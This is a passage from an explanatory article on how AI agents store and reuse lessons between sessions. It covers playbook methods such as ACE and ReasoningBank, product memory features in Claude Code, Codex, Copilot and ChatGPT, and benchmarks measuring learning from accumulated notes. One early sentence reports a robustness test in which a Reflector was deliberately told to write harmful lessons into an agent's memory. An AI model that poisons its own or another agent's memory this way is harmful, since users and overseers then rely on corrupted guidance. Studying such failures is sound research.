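ACE did worse where feedback was poor. In one financial test, the model labels terms in company filings with one of 139 categories. ACE raised the base model's score from 70.7 percent to 76.7 when it learned during the test and was given the correct answer after each question, but without the answers the score fell to 67.3. A wrong label does not crash a program, so without the answers the Reflector had no sign that a label was wrong. Zhang and colleagues also instructed a Reflector to write harmful lessons. When it did so in one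 round out of every five, the score was still 76.1 percent, above the base model's, but harmful lessons in every round lowered it to 66.7.

The designers reported all of these figures themselves. When Pham and colleagues retested ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, the same procedure could write a helpful playbook one time and a damaging one the next.

### ReasoningBank: retrieving lessons by similarity

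Dynamic Cheatsheet and ACE put the whole playbook in the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' *ReasoningBank* (2025) keeps a larger collection of lessons and retrieves those that resemble the current task. The lessons describe general strategies, which the model draws from both successes worth repeating and failures to avoid.

Retrieval by similarity usually works by turning the new task $d$ and each stored text $s$ into embeddings, $e(d)$ and $e(s)$, and computing the cosine of the angle between them:

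$$\mathrm{sim}(d,s) = \frac{e(d)\cdot e(s)}{\lVert e(d)\rVert\,\lVert e(s)\rVert}$$

A value near 1 means the two texts have similar meanings. The system then gives the agent the few entries with the highest values, or every entry above a set threshold.

ReasoningBank also has the agent attempt the same task several times. Comparing a successful attempt with a failed one shows more precisely which decision mattered, and the resulting lessons guide later attempts toward more promising approaches. The paper reports that the system consistently improved performance and reduced repeated exploration.

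### Strategy, recovery and optimisation tips

Fang and colleagues, at IBM Research, combined retrieval with a more detailed reading of the transcript. Their system first traces each outcome back to the decision that caused it, which may lie many steps earlier. It then writes one of three kinds of tip:

- A strategy tip comes from a run that went smoothly, for example "check the cart, the delivery address and the payment method before starting the checkout".
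- A recovery tip comes from a run that hit an error and overcame it. If the checkout fails because no payment method exists, the agent should add one before it tries again.
- An optimisation tip comes from a run that succeeded wastefully, such as one that removed items from a cart one by one when a single command would have emptied it.

Each tip states when it applies and which steps to take, and records which transcript it came from so that someone can check its evidence. The system can also cut a transcript into subtasks, such as logging in, fetching a list or processing the results, and write separate tips for each. A tip about logging in to a music app can then help an agent log in to a payment app. Before storing the tips, the system merges those about the same subtask. Where two tips conflict, it favours the one from a successful run.

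The test used GPT-4.1 for both the agent and the tip writer, and the figures are for AppWorld tasks that were not used to write the tips.

| Lessons in the prompt | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed in every variant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.0% |
| Whole-task tips from the three most similar tasks | 66.7% | 48.2% |
| Whole-task tips with similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Whole-task tips with similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
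| Subtask tips with similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Subtask tips that a model selected | 73.2% | 64.3% |

Memory raised the share of completed tasks by at most about four points, but it raised the share of fully completed scenarios by up to 14. The tips seem to have helped mainly by making the agent more consistent, so it failed less often on one variant of a task it could otherwise do. On the hardest tasks, the share of completed scenarios rose from 19.1 to 47.6 percent. Those percentages are consistent with an increase from four to ten out of 21 scenarios, so this result rests on few cases.

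IBM's design and ACE both completed 64.3 percent of scenarios in this set, but they ran on different base models, and their plain agents started from different scores. The figures therefore do not show whether IBM's design is better.

### One run under three designs

Monday's run on the billing system can show how the designs differ. Its transcript records eleven failed tests, two useless rewrites of the function, and then the reset script that cleared the leftover rows causing the failures.

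Suppose the agent already has two notes, one about rounding amounts of money and one about who approves changes to invoices. To add a third, the curator in Dynamic Cheatsheet has to rewrite the whole sheet, perhaps as "Round to the penny only at the end. Ask finance before changing a sent invoice. Run the reset script before the billing tests, because failures that name unfamiliar customers come from leftover rows." If the old note on invoices listed an exception, the curator could lose it in the rewrite.

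Under ACE, the Reflector would trace the root cause to the agent's assumption that its own change had broken the tests. The Curator would return one new entry, such as "When many billing tests fail at once, look for leftover rows and run the reset script before changing any code." The program would give the entry an identifier, set both its counters to zero, and leave the two old notes unchanged.

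ReasoningBank's lessons are more general, so its entry might be "When many tests fail after a small change, check the shared test data before rewriting the change." If Monday's agent had instead kept changing the function until the tests passed against the leftover rows, and a reviewer had rejected the result, ReasoningBank could have stored a warning against doing that.

On Tuesday the ticket about tax on refunds arrives. With Dynamic Cheatsheet or ACE, the agent has all three notes in its prompt before it opens a file, though two may be irrelevant to refunds. If it follows the note about the reset script and the tests pass, ACE's Reflector can mark that note as helpful. With retrieval, the harness first compares the ticket with the stored lessons. The one lesson that would save the agent half the morning is about failing tests, and its wording has little in common with a ticket about tax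 and refunds, so the search may well miss it.

### Loading everything or retrieving a few entries

A complete playbook takes up space in every call to the model. In ACE's AppWorld test, the plain agent read about 172,000 input tokens per task, and the agent with the playbook read about 366,000. Each task took around fifteen calls, and the playbook added about 13,600 tokens to each call. Retrieving five 100-token tips for each call instead would add only about 7,500 tokens per task.

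The bill grows by less than the token count, because model providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt that they have recently processed and cached. In Zhang and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1, 91.8 percent of ACE's input came from this cache, which cut the input cost by 82.6 percent from the full price. The plain agent's prompt would also benefit from the cache, so ACE still costs more than having no playbook. A cached playbook also takes up as much of the context window as an uncached one.

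Zhang and colleagues argue that models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed guidance and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. Their results on AppWorld support this for playbooks of that size. But the content has to be useful. When Suzgun and colleagues pasted every earlier AIME question and answer into the prompt without editing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.7 percent, against 50.0 percent with the edited sheet. Zhang and colleagues also say that some tasks gain more from a few concise instructions, and that a puzzle like the Game of 24 may need only one stored rule.

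Retrieval saves tokens but can leave out what the agent needs. When Fang and colleagues' agent received tips from only the three most similar tasks, it did worse than an agent with no memory. Setting the similarity threshold too high can also exclude useful tips, since "I want an Amazon Prime membership" and "Sign me up for Amazon Prime" can score below 0.85 although they mean the same thing. Setting it too low brings in tips from unrelated tasks, which probably explains why a threshold of 0.5 did worse than 0.6. Even relevant tips can make the agent do worse. On easy training tasks that the agent without tips always completed, the agent with tips completed 94.4 percent.

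Having a model choose the tips takes an extra call per task, but the model can reason about what the task will involve. It can infer that a checkout needs a payment method even if the request never mentions payment. In the billing example, it could infer that fixing refunds will end with running the billing tests. In Fang and colleagues' test, the agent completed 64.3 percent of scenarios when a model chose the tips, up from 57.1 percent with a similarity search over the same subtask tips.

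Loading the whole playbook seems safer than retrieving parts of it when the playbook covers one kind of work and is about the size of the one ACE built. The extra tokens show up on the bill, but an agent cannot notice when retrieval misses a lesson it needs. A company-wide store with thousands of entries would not fit in the context window, so its agents have to rely on retrieval.

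## What do today's coding and assistant agents remember between sessions?

Commercial products mostly load playbooks in two ways, putting a short text into the context window at the start of a session and leaving longer notes in files that the agent can open later. They differ more in whether people write the text, as with Claude Code's CLAUDE.md files, or the agent does, as with Claude Code's auto memory.

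### Instruction files

Instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md, are plain text files written mostly by people and usually kept beside the code in a repository, the folder that holds a software project and its history. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads AGENTS.md, a format that many other agents also support. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 open-source repositories with such a file. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, keeps its rules in a folder named `.cursor/rules/`.

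Teams can reuse text across these formats. Claude Code does not read AGENTS.md directly, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a CLAUDE.md file containing the line `@AGENTS.md` imports it. Claude Code's setup command also copies the relevant parts of a project's Cursor rules into the CLAUDE.md file it drafts.

The billing company's IT department can install a company-wide CLAUDE.md that developers cannot switch off, the billing team can keep another in the repository, and each developer can keep a private one. Claude Code joins them in order, from the broadest to the most specific. If instructions in two files conflict, Claude may follow either one.

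Codex also joins its files, in order from the project's top folder down to the folder where the user launched it. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, it stops adding files once they total 32 KiB, unless the user raises the limit. A long general file can therefore leave no room for the rules for the folder in which the agent is working.

Claude Code has a much looser limit and loads any CLAUDE.md file of up to 4 MiB in full, about a million tokens at four characters per token. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less reliably.

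Claude Code can also attach a rule to certain files, so that the rule loads only when Claude reads one of them. A similarity search might not match Tuesday's ticket about tax on refunds with the lesson about the test database, but a rule attached to the billing folder would load as soon as Claude opened the billing code, however the ticket was worded. Someone has to know in advance, though, which files the rule belongs to.

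### Memory that Claude writes

Claude Code keeps its auto memory in a separate folder on the user's computer for each repository. The folder contains an index, MEMORY.md, with one line per memory, and a separate file for each memory's details. The first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is shorter, load at the start of every session. Claude opens the other files when it judges it needs them, so each file's line in the index has to show that the file is worth opening. At four characters per token, 25 KB is about 6,000 tokens, less than half the size of the playbook that ACE added to each call in its AppWorld test.

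Claude might not save Monday's lesson about the test database in this folder. Anthropic says Claude skips anything it can work out from the code, including debugging fixes, and the reset script is in the code. If the developer had typed "always reset the test database first", that would count as a correction, which is a kind of note Claude does save. Even then, the note would stay on that developer's computer, so a colleague who took Tuesday's ticket on another machine would start without it unless somebody had copied it into the shared CLAUDE.md.

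Anthropic also offers a *Memory tool* to developers who build their own agents. Claude issues commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete files, and the developer's program carries them out on storage the developer controls. Turning on the tool adds an instruction to the prompt telling Claude to look through its memory folder before doing anything else and to assume its context window could be reset at any moment. The tool has no fixed size limit, though Anthropic suggests that developers cap file sizes.

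For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends having the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading both and ends by updating the log. The log saves the agent from exploring the project again, but most of it has no use once the project is finished, whereas a lesson about how the company's tests behave would remain useful.

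Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own platform, gives an agent a memory store that looks like an ordinary folder. The agent reads and writes files there with its usual commands. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a company-wide store that agents can only read and a separate store for each user that agents can also change. Several agents can share a store, so they may try to write to it at the same time. The service records which session made each change, and developers can restore an earlier version.

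### Memory in Copilot, Codex and ChatGPT

Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, comes closest to having a team memory. It keeps facts about a repository, which all Copilot Memory users on that repository share, separate from each user's preferences. One Copilot product can use what another has saved. In an example from GitHub (2026), Copilot records that the software's version number appears in several places that must match. An agent that later changes one also updates the others, and Copilot's code review can warn an inexperienced developer who misses one.

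Copilot stores each fact about a repository with citations to the code that supports it. Before using a fact, it checks those citations against the current code and discards the fact if the code no longer supports it. This protects against some mistakes, but it may also limit what Copilot can remember. For example, a rule that finance must approve changes to invoices may appear nowhere in the code, so Copilot would have nothing to cite.

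Copilot saves facts about a repository only in response to actions by people who can change it. In May 2026, GitHub changed the prompt that asks permission to save a memory so that it shows whether the entry will be private or visible to all contributors (GitHub, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code*, deleting a fact removes it for everyone, but asking the agent to forget it only marks it down.

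Codex can write memories too, though the feature was off by default in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for a while, then turns useful parts of it into files on the user's computer. It skips short conversations and removes passwords and other secrets. Users can exclude conversations in which Codex searched the web or used outside tools. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md and to treat memories as an aid to recall.

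ChatGPT, a general assistant, mostly remembers things about the user. In 2024 it kept a list of saved memories that could go out of date, as a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore did once the trip ended. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, introduced a version that reviews past chats in the background and keeps revising what it has stored. (Anthropic gave its own offline review the same name.) OpenAI tests whether this memory helps ChatGPT recall facts about the user, follow the user's preferences and account for the passage of time. An employee with years in a job does all three, but the tests do not measure whether ChatGPT gets better at a task with practice.

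The new version is also harder to inspect than the old list. Users can see and correct a summary, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may omit details that ChatGPT still uses. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any file or connected app that contains it.

### The products compared

These tables follow the makers' own documentation as it stood between April and October 2026, with one limit and one loading rule from elsewhere.

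| Memory | Who writes it | Where it is | When the agent reads it | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md | People, sometimes from Claude's draft | Repository, user's home folder or company-managed location | Start of every session; files in subfolders when Claude works there | 4 MiB per file |
| AGENTS.md in Codex | Mostly people | Repository and Codex's home folder | Start of each run | 32 KiB in total by default |
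| Claude Code auto memory | Claude | User's computer | Index at the start of each session, other files as needed | 200 lines or 25 KB of the index at the start |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Claude | Developer's own storage | Before each task and as needed | No fixed limit |
| Managed Agents memory | Agents and developers | Anthropic's platform | Description at the start of each session, files as needed | 100 KB per memory in April 2026 |
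| Copilot Memory | Copilot | GitHub | Most recent repository memories at the start of each session, as of January 2026 | None stated |
| Codex memories | Codex | User's computer | Later conversations | None stated |
| ChatGPT memory | ChatGPT, sometimes at the user's request | User's OpenAI account | When ChatGPT judges it relevant | None for what it can draw from past chats |

The 100 KB limit is less certain than the rest because it comes from a post on DEV Community, where programmers publish their own articles. Managed Agents memory was still in beta in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, and Copilot Memory was in public preview in June.

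| Memory | Who shares it | What a person can see, edit or restore |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md | The team, if the file is in the repository | Everything, including old versions in the repository's history |
| Claude Code auto memory | One user on one computer | Can read, edit and delete the files; no restore function documented |
| Anthropic's memory tool | Whoever the developer allows | Whatever the developer provides |
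| Managed Agents memory | Any agents the developer connects | Developers can view, edit and return to old versions |
| Copilot Memory | Everyone using it on a repository; preferences stay with one user | Repository owners can view and delete facts, users can do the same for their preferences; no restore function documented |
| Codex memories | One user on one computer | Can read the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
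| ChatGPT memory | One user | A summary to correct or delete; saved memories have a version history on some plans |

Managed Agents gives developers the most control over the notes an agent writes, because they can trace a bad note to its session and undo the change. Most other self-written memories let a person delete a mistaken note, but someone has to notice it first.

### Do instruction files help coding agents?

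Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether agents solve more programming tasks when they have an instruction file. They used Claude Code, Qwen Code and two versions of Codex, each with a different base model. The tasks were two sets of real problems from Python projects, and a task counted as solved if the agent's code passed tests.

- SWE-bench Lite is a standard set of 300 tasks from 11 popular projects. None of the projects had an instruction file, so Gloaguen and colleagues compared having no file with having one that the model wrote.
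- CTXBENCH is a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added a file. This allowed a three-way comparison between no file, a model-written file and the developers' own.

Each agent generated the model-written files by running the setup command its maker recommends. The changes below are averages across the four agents, compared with having no file.

| File | Tasks | Success rate | Steps per task | Cost |
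|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +2.45 | +20% |
| Model-written | CTXBENCH | −2% (p = 0.37) | +3.92 | +23% |
| Developer-written | CTXBENCH | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | +3.34 | +19% |

The *p* value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the file had no effect, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. None of the changes in success comes close to that threshold, while the extra cost of the model-written files is very unlikely to be due to chance. Developer-written files beat model-written ones with a *p* value of 0.038, but this was one of four comparisons and is weak evidence by itself. The developers' files helped every agent except Claude Code.

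The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, against fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the added cost. Almost every file written by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but the overviews did not help agents find the right place to work. Agents with a file took about as many steps to reach a file that the real fix had changed as agents without one, and sometimes more. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written files for now and limiting human-written files to requirements that the project's documentation does not already cover.

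These results provide little evidence about the value of lessons from experience. A setup command reads the code once and summarises it. The agent can read the same code during the task, so the summary mostly repeats what it could find anyway. Monday's note about the test database, however, records something that took half a session to discover. The study also covers only Python, a language that models handle well, and its score counts following a team's conventions only when a test checks them.

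In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran a smaller experiment that examined more closely why agents fail. Claude Code received 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent tried each of its tasks three times under each of three conditions: with no file, with the project's AGENTS.md in its prompt, and with a set of reference pages it could open when it chose. Claude Code solved 53.3 percent of its attempts without a file and 55.6 percent in both other conditions. Codex solved 58.8 percent without a file, 56.9 percent with AGENTS.md, and 52.9 percent with the reference pages.

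Khatri then examined the attempts that had narrowly failed. In one, the task called for renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a login had failed. Nothing in the project's AGENTS.md would have corrected this wrong design choice. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimated that it would have detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57 percent of the time.

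One of the three projects, a compiler called opshin, had an AGENTS.md file that included a warning, much like the billing lesson, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and the average attempt fell from 2,689 seconds to 2,066. Khatri found this pattern after the fact, in only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving. Claude Code was also slower with a file on another project, whose tests ran quickly. But an earlier study by Lulla and colleagues, which Khatri cites, found that AGENTS.md files made Codex-type agents faster. Notes may save time when they contain a fact that is slow to discover, even if they rarely turn a failure into a success.

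### Anthropic's 39 percent

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduces a memory tool together with context editing, which deletes old tool results from the context window when it is nearly full. On Anthropic's internal set of search tasks, the two features together improved performance by 39 percent over an agent with neither, and context editing alone improved it by 29 percent.

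Most of the gain therefore came from context editing, which clears out the context window and carries nothing from one session to the next. If an agent scored 50 points with neither feature, context editing would raise its score to 64.5, and adding the memory tool would raise it to 69.5, about 8 percent more. Anthropic did not publish a result for the memory tool alone, the number of tasks, or the scores behind the percentages, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the 8 percent difference is due to chance.

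The 8 percent may not come from learning between tasks either. An agent on a long search can lose an early finding when the harness clears its context window, but if it saved the finding to a file, it can look it up later in the same task. Anthropic did not report whether the agents kept their files from one task to the next, so the figure doesn't show that memory between tasks helped.

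## Do agents get better at a job as their notes accumulate?

To measure the memory gain, researchers run an agent through the same sequence of tasks twice, once with its memory kept and once with its memory wiped before every task. If $r_t^{\text{kept}}$ and $r_t^{\text{wiped}}$ are its scores on task $t$, the memory gain over $N$ tasks is

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\left(r_t^{\text{kept}} - r_t^{\text{wiped}}\right)$$

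To test whether notes help, an agent's scores can be compared with those from a run in which its notes are wiped. A hard task lowers both scores, so differences in difficulty mostly cancel out. Without the wiped run, those differences can look like learning. For example, if two agents each work through four tasks that happen to get easier, both agents' scores can rise even if neither has learned anything.

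| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, memory kept | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Agent A, memory wiped | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| Agent B, memory kept | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Agent B, memory wiped | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 |

Agent A's score climbs from 60 to 90, as a new employee's might, but it climbs just as far with its memory wiped, so its gain from memory is zero. Memory adds 15 points to Agent B's average, although B never scores above 50. A company choosing between them today should still pick A, which does better work, but it has no reason to expect A's notes to improve that work over the next year.

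*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which agents estimate how long patients with a fictional disease will survive. GPT-5.4 with its full history had the highest total of the twelve systems tested, 0.957, but it would have scored 0.994 with its memory wiped, so it learned nothing measurable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest total, −0.784, but the largest gain from memory, 0.795.

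Because their tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the headroom, the distance between the wiped agent's average score and the best possible one:

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{kept}} - \bar r^{\text{wiped}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{wiped}}}$$

Agent B had 75 points of headroom and gained 15, so its normalised gain is 20 percent.

### Six tasks with something to learn

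Most tests of agents consist of unrelated tasks, so even a perfect memory would not improve an agent's results. Asawa and colleagues built six sequences of tasks, each with a hidden regularity that all its tasks share. The regularity is specific to the sequence, so a model cannot know it from training and has to discover it by doing the tasks. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence to check that it resembled real work and that knowledge from early tasks would help on later ones.

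| Sequence | What the agent does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixes 19 bugs in two Python projects, in as few steps as possible | Where the main code is and how to run each project's tests |
| Database | Answers 40 questions about an undocumented database of product reviews, with up to 15 exploratory queries each | What the abbreviated names mean, and quirks such as prices in cents for one product group and in dollars for the others |
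| Radio | Reports which channels are in use after each of 90 scans | The full set of 13 channels, including those that are silent for long stretches |
| Disease | Estimates survival for 36 groups of patients, 20 times, from five differently biased studies | Which patient traits matter, although each study names and codes them differently |
| Poker | Plays 120 hands against opponents that follow fixed rules | Each opponent's habits, such as calling every bet |
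| Sales | Forecasts furniture sales at three stores, 12 times, seeing only one store's past year | Growth rates and price effects that stay the same throughout |

Some sequences also change partway through. After the twentieth database question, a migration renames one table and adds a new price column but leaves the outdated one in place. An agent that trusts its earlier findings will look in the wrong place.

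Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain of any system when it kept its whole conversation in the context window, capturing 25.4 percent of its headroom on average. By sequence, this works out to about 71 percent in sales forecasting, 25 in the database, 24 in radio, 23 in software, 7 in disease and 3 in poker, so nearly half of the average comes from sales forecasting. No system learned much about the disease, and most seemed to follow chance correlations in whichever study they were reading.

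### Full history against notes

Asawa and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with five kinds of memory, which allows a comparison with the model held fixed.

| What GPT-5.4 kept | Share of headroom gained | Cost of all six sequences |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history, in its context window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Facts that a program called Mem0 extracts, with the ten most relevant retrieved at each step | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
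| One long conversation in Codex, compacted as it grew | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| An ACE playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| A notepad that the model rewrote as it worked | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history beat ACE and the notepad, but Mem0 matched it on gain while scoring lower overall. Sonnet 4.6 also gained more from its history than from a notepad (25.4 against 18.2 percent). The figure for Codex is the least certain in the table because Codex ran most sequences only once, and repeated attempts at writing a playbook can turn out very differently.

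The main advantage of the full history is that nobody has to guess what later tasks will need. The radio sequence is an extreme case, because the right answer lists every channel that has ever appeared. Over 90 scans, GPT-5.4 gained 26.4 points with its full history, 14.0 with Mem0 and 0.02 with ACE. On the database, Mem0 produced a larger gain than the full history (12.9 points against 8.3). Most of the database questions depend on a few separate facts, such as which column records verified purchases, and retrieval probably works well for such facts.

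Notes can also make an agent perform worse than it would with no memory. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands when it started every hand afresh, but only 115 with its notepad. The opponent's style changed four times, so notes on how to beat one style could have been bad advice against the next. In another case, an agent with a notepad reached its fifteenth disease study and found that the data lacked the traits defining 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had covered those traits. The agent decided that the groups belonged to another study and gave all 28 the same three survival figures.

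Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualSkillBench*, found a similar result on more ordinary work. They ordered 100 tasks from easy to hard in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, agents received feedback and could write or revise skills, which are reusable instructions similar to playbook entries. Working in sequence did better than starting each task fresh in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by an average of 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1. That count excludes tasks on which either version of the agent failed to produce a valid answer. With those tasks included, it was 13 of 15.

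The agents that worked in sequence kept both their earlier history and their skills, so Guan and colleagues reran GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three of the fields with the history and feedback but without the skills.

| What the agent kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.469 |
| History and feedback | 0.585 |
| History, feedback and its own skills | 0.582 |

On average, agents that kept their history did no better when they also wrote skills. Agents with skills did better in five of six comparisons on questions with one exact answer and tied in the sixth, but they did worse in five of six on open-ended tasks, which another model graded against a list of criteria. Guan and colleagues suggest that written skills make agents more consistent on tasks with a fixed procedure but keep them too close to old solutions on open-ended ones.

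Both studies use sequences of at most 120 tasks, few enough to fit into the context window or survive compaction, so neither shows that an agent could do without notes in a long job. An agent with its whole history in the window is in effect still on its first run. A year of billing tickets would overflow any current window, and context rot would set in long before that. The studies do show how much current note-taking methods lose compared with keeping the full history, when the history is short enough to keep.

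### Newer models on the same tests

Anthropic returned to the database sequence in November 2026 with newer models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on Anthropic's research post in *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*. According to that report, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.833 with memory and 0.644 without it.

On this sequence, a correct answer earns 1 minus the share of the 15 allowed exploratory queries that the agent used. If Opus 5.5 answered every question correctly, memory cut its exploration from about five queries per question to between two and three. That is roughly the improvement one would hope to see in an employee who had learned the company's database.

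Assuming that Anthropic kept the benchmark's scoring, the new results also show that much of the recent progress came from the models themselves. The best system on this sequence in June, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.55 with memory and 0.21 without. Five months later, Opus 5.5 without memory beat the June system with memory. Memory added 0.35 points in June and 0.18 in November, because the stronger model had less left to learn, but the share of the gap to a perfect score that memory closed rose from 44 to 53 percent. These are Anthropic's own figures for its own models, on a sequence where useful knowledge fits unusually well into short notes.

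Anthropic also found that Claude gave better answers as its notes accumulated. Claude built an internal wiki from about 350,000 company documents over repeated rounds of dreaming. As the dreaming expanded from 2 sessions to 128, the share of answers to 25 questions that met the standard rose from 13 to 48 percent. But the wiki held knowledge that was already in the documents, and much of the benefit was available through search. With a search tool, the agent scored 54 percent without the wiki and 61 percent with it.

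Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether agents improve as they repeatedly play the opening segment of *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, chose an obscure game so that models would not know good strategies from training. The segment takes a person two to four hours and has 21 objectives. Agents got the rulebook, a card database and a place to write notes, and were told that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count.

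Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs. They failed at two things that a person would probably have practised, avoiding fatigue and trying different decks. Fatigue is the game's form of damage, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round, a player choosing at random takes 3.5, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1. A strong deck can score up to twice as much as a weak one, but during practice every model used a single type of deck at least half the time, and some used only one type.

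Epoch AI then gave the agents a strategy guide from an experienced player. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide that later replaced it had a larger effect. Agents in July therefore had trouble both writing good advice and using it.

At the end of July, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page introduced a learning score, which is an agent's result after ten playthroughs minus the same model's result when it gets only two and must do its best from the start. Each result is the better of the last two playthroughs. The early learning scores were zero or negative, but by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three.

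This learning score measures what eight extra rounds of practice add. It differs slightly from the memory gain because the agent with two playthroughs can still take notes. Some of the improvement since July may also come from changes to the test, since Epoch AI found that changing when a harness compacts the conversation could by itself shift some models' scores by one to three objectives. But the learning score compares a model with itself, so a general rise in scores would not be enough to produce it.

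GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it worked out how to exploit one card that lets a player skip most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. Earlier models had used the card without seeing its full potential, and the best human player had used it too. On 22 September, Epoch AI banned the card and published Astra's score from games without it. Several other leading models did about as well after the ban as before. A high score with the card is evidence of learning only if Astra found the trick through practice, which can't be determined from the score alone. If it did, the lesson would be ideal for a playbook, since "always build around this card" fits on one line.

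### What harnesses save when left alone

In the board game, the notes are general advice for one long task. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) is closer to the billing job, where particular kinds of work come back after a break with new details. It uses puzzles from ARC, a test in which a solver sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. An agent met 25 rules eight times each, in bursts with long gaps between them. The grids were newly generated each time, so the agent could reuse a saved rule but not a saved answer.

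Agents paid for what they needed. Each example pair cost one point, each wrong answer cost one, and failing the puzzle cost sixteen. Lenton and colleagues measured the share of this spending that memory saved:

$$S = \frac{U_{\text{wiped}} - U_{\text{kept}}}{U_{\text{wiped}}}$$

If the agent with its memory wiped uses 40 percent of its budget and the agent with memory uses 30 percent, $S$ is 0.25. $S$ was measured after the sequence had ended, on new grids from the 25 familiar rules and on 100 puzzles with rules the agent had never seen.

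The main tests used an agent harness called prime-agent with two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. Each saving in the table is relative to the same method after a wipe, with both tested on the familiar rules.

| What carried over between puzzles | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the harness saved by itself | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Every example the agent had paid for, replayed free | 0.37 | 0.44 |
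| Programs, after instructions to write, check and reuse one per rule | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Programs in a library built for the purpose, without the harness | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Changed weights, trained to imitate GLM | 0.57 | not tested |

On their own, the harnesses achieved almost no saving. GLM did somewhat better over three runs, with a saving of 0.25, but keeping the old examples would have saved more. GLM had written down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness often failed to show it the right one. The harness displayed only six notes at the start of each session, chosen before the puzzle was known, so the model received the right rule on just 40 of the 154 occasions when it could have helped.

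Lenton and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses, and it did not measurably reduce spending in any of them unprompted. Prime-agent kept a note for later sessions only if the agent marked it as global, which the agent never did. Hermes-agent loaded its saved skills every time, but they contained general advice that did not reduce spending. Openclaw never moved anything into its long-term memory. When the researchers told the agents to store one program per rule, the savings in the same three harnesses were 0.62 to 0.72. The instructions worked because someone who understood the task had already decided what was worth storing, a decision a learning agent would have to make itself.

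Even the best programs did not help with unfamiliar rules. Qwen's program library saved 0.03 and GLM's saved 0.05, both within the range of chance. Training Qwen's weights, by contrast, saved 0.29 on unfamiliar puzzles. Lenton and colleagues had Qwen attempt the puzzles and, between rounds, trained it to make the moves GLM would have made in the same situations. Afterward it solved 47 to 52 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles per attempt at the test, up from 13 to 26. Part of this gain came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained Qwen solved 31 puzzles in a plain loop and only 18 inside prime-agent. But the trained model also beat the plain-loop score, so it had learned something about the puzzles too. This training relied on a stronger model's moves, which makes it different from keeping notes.

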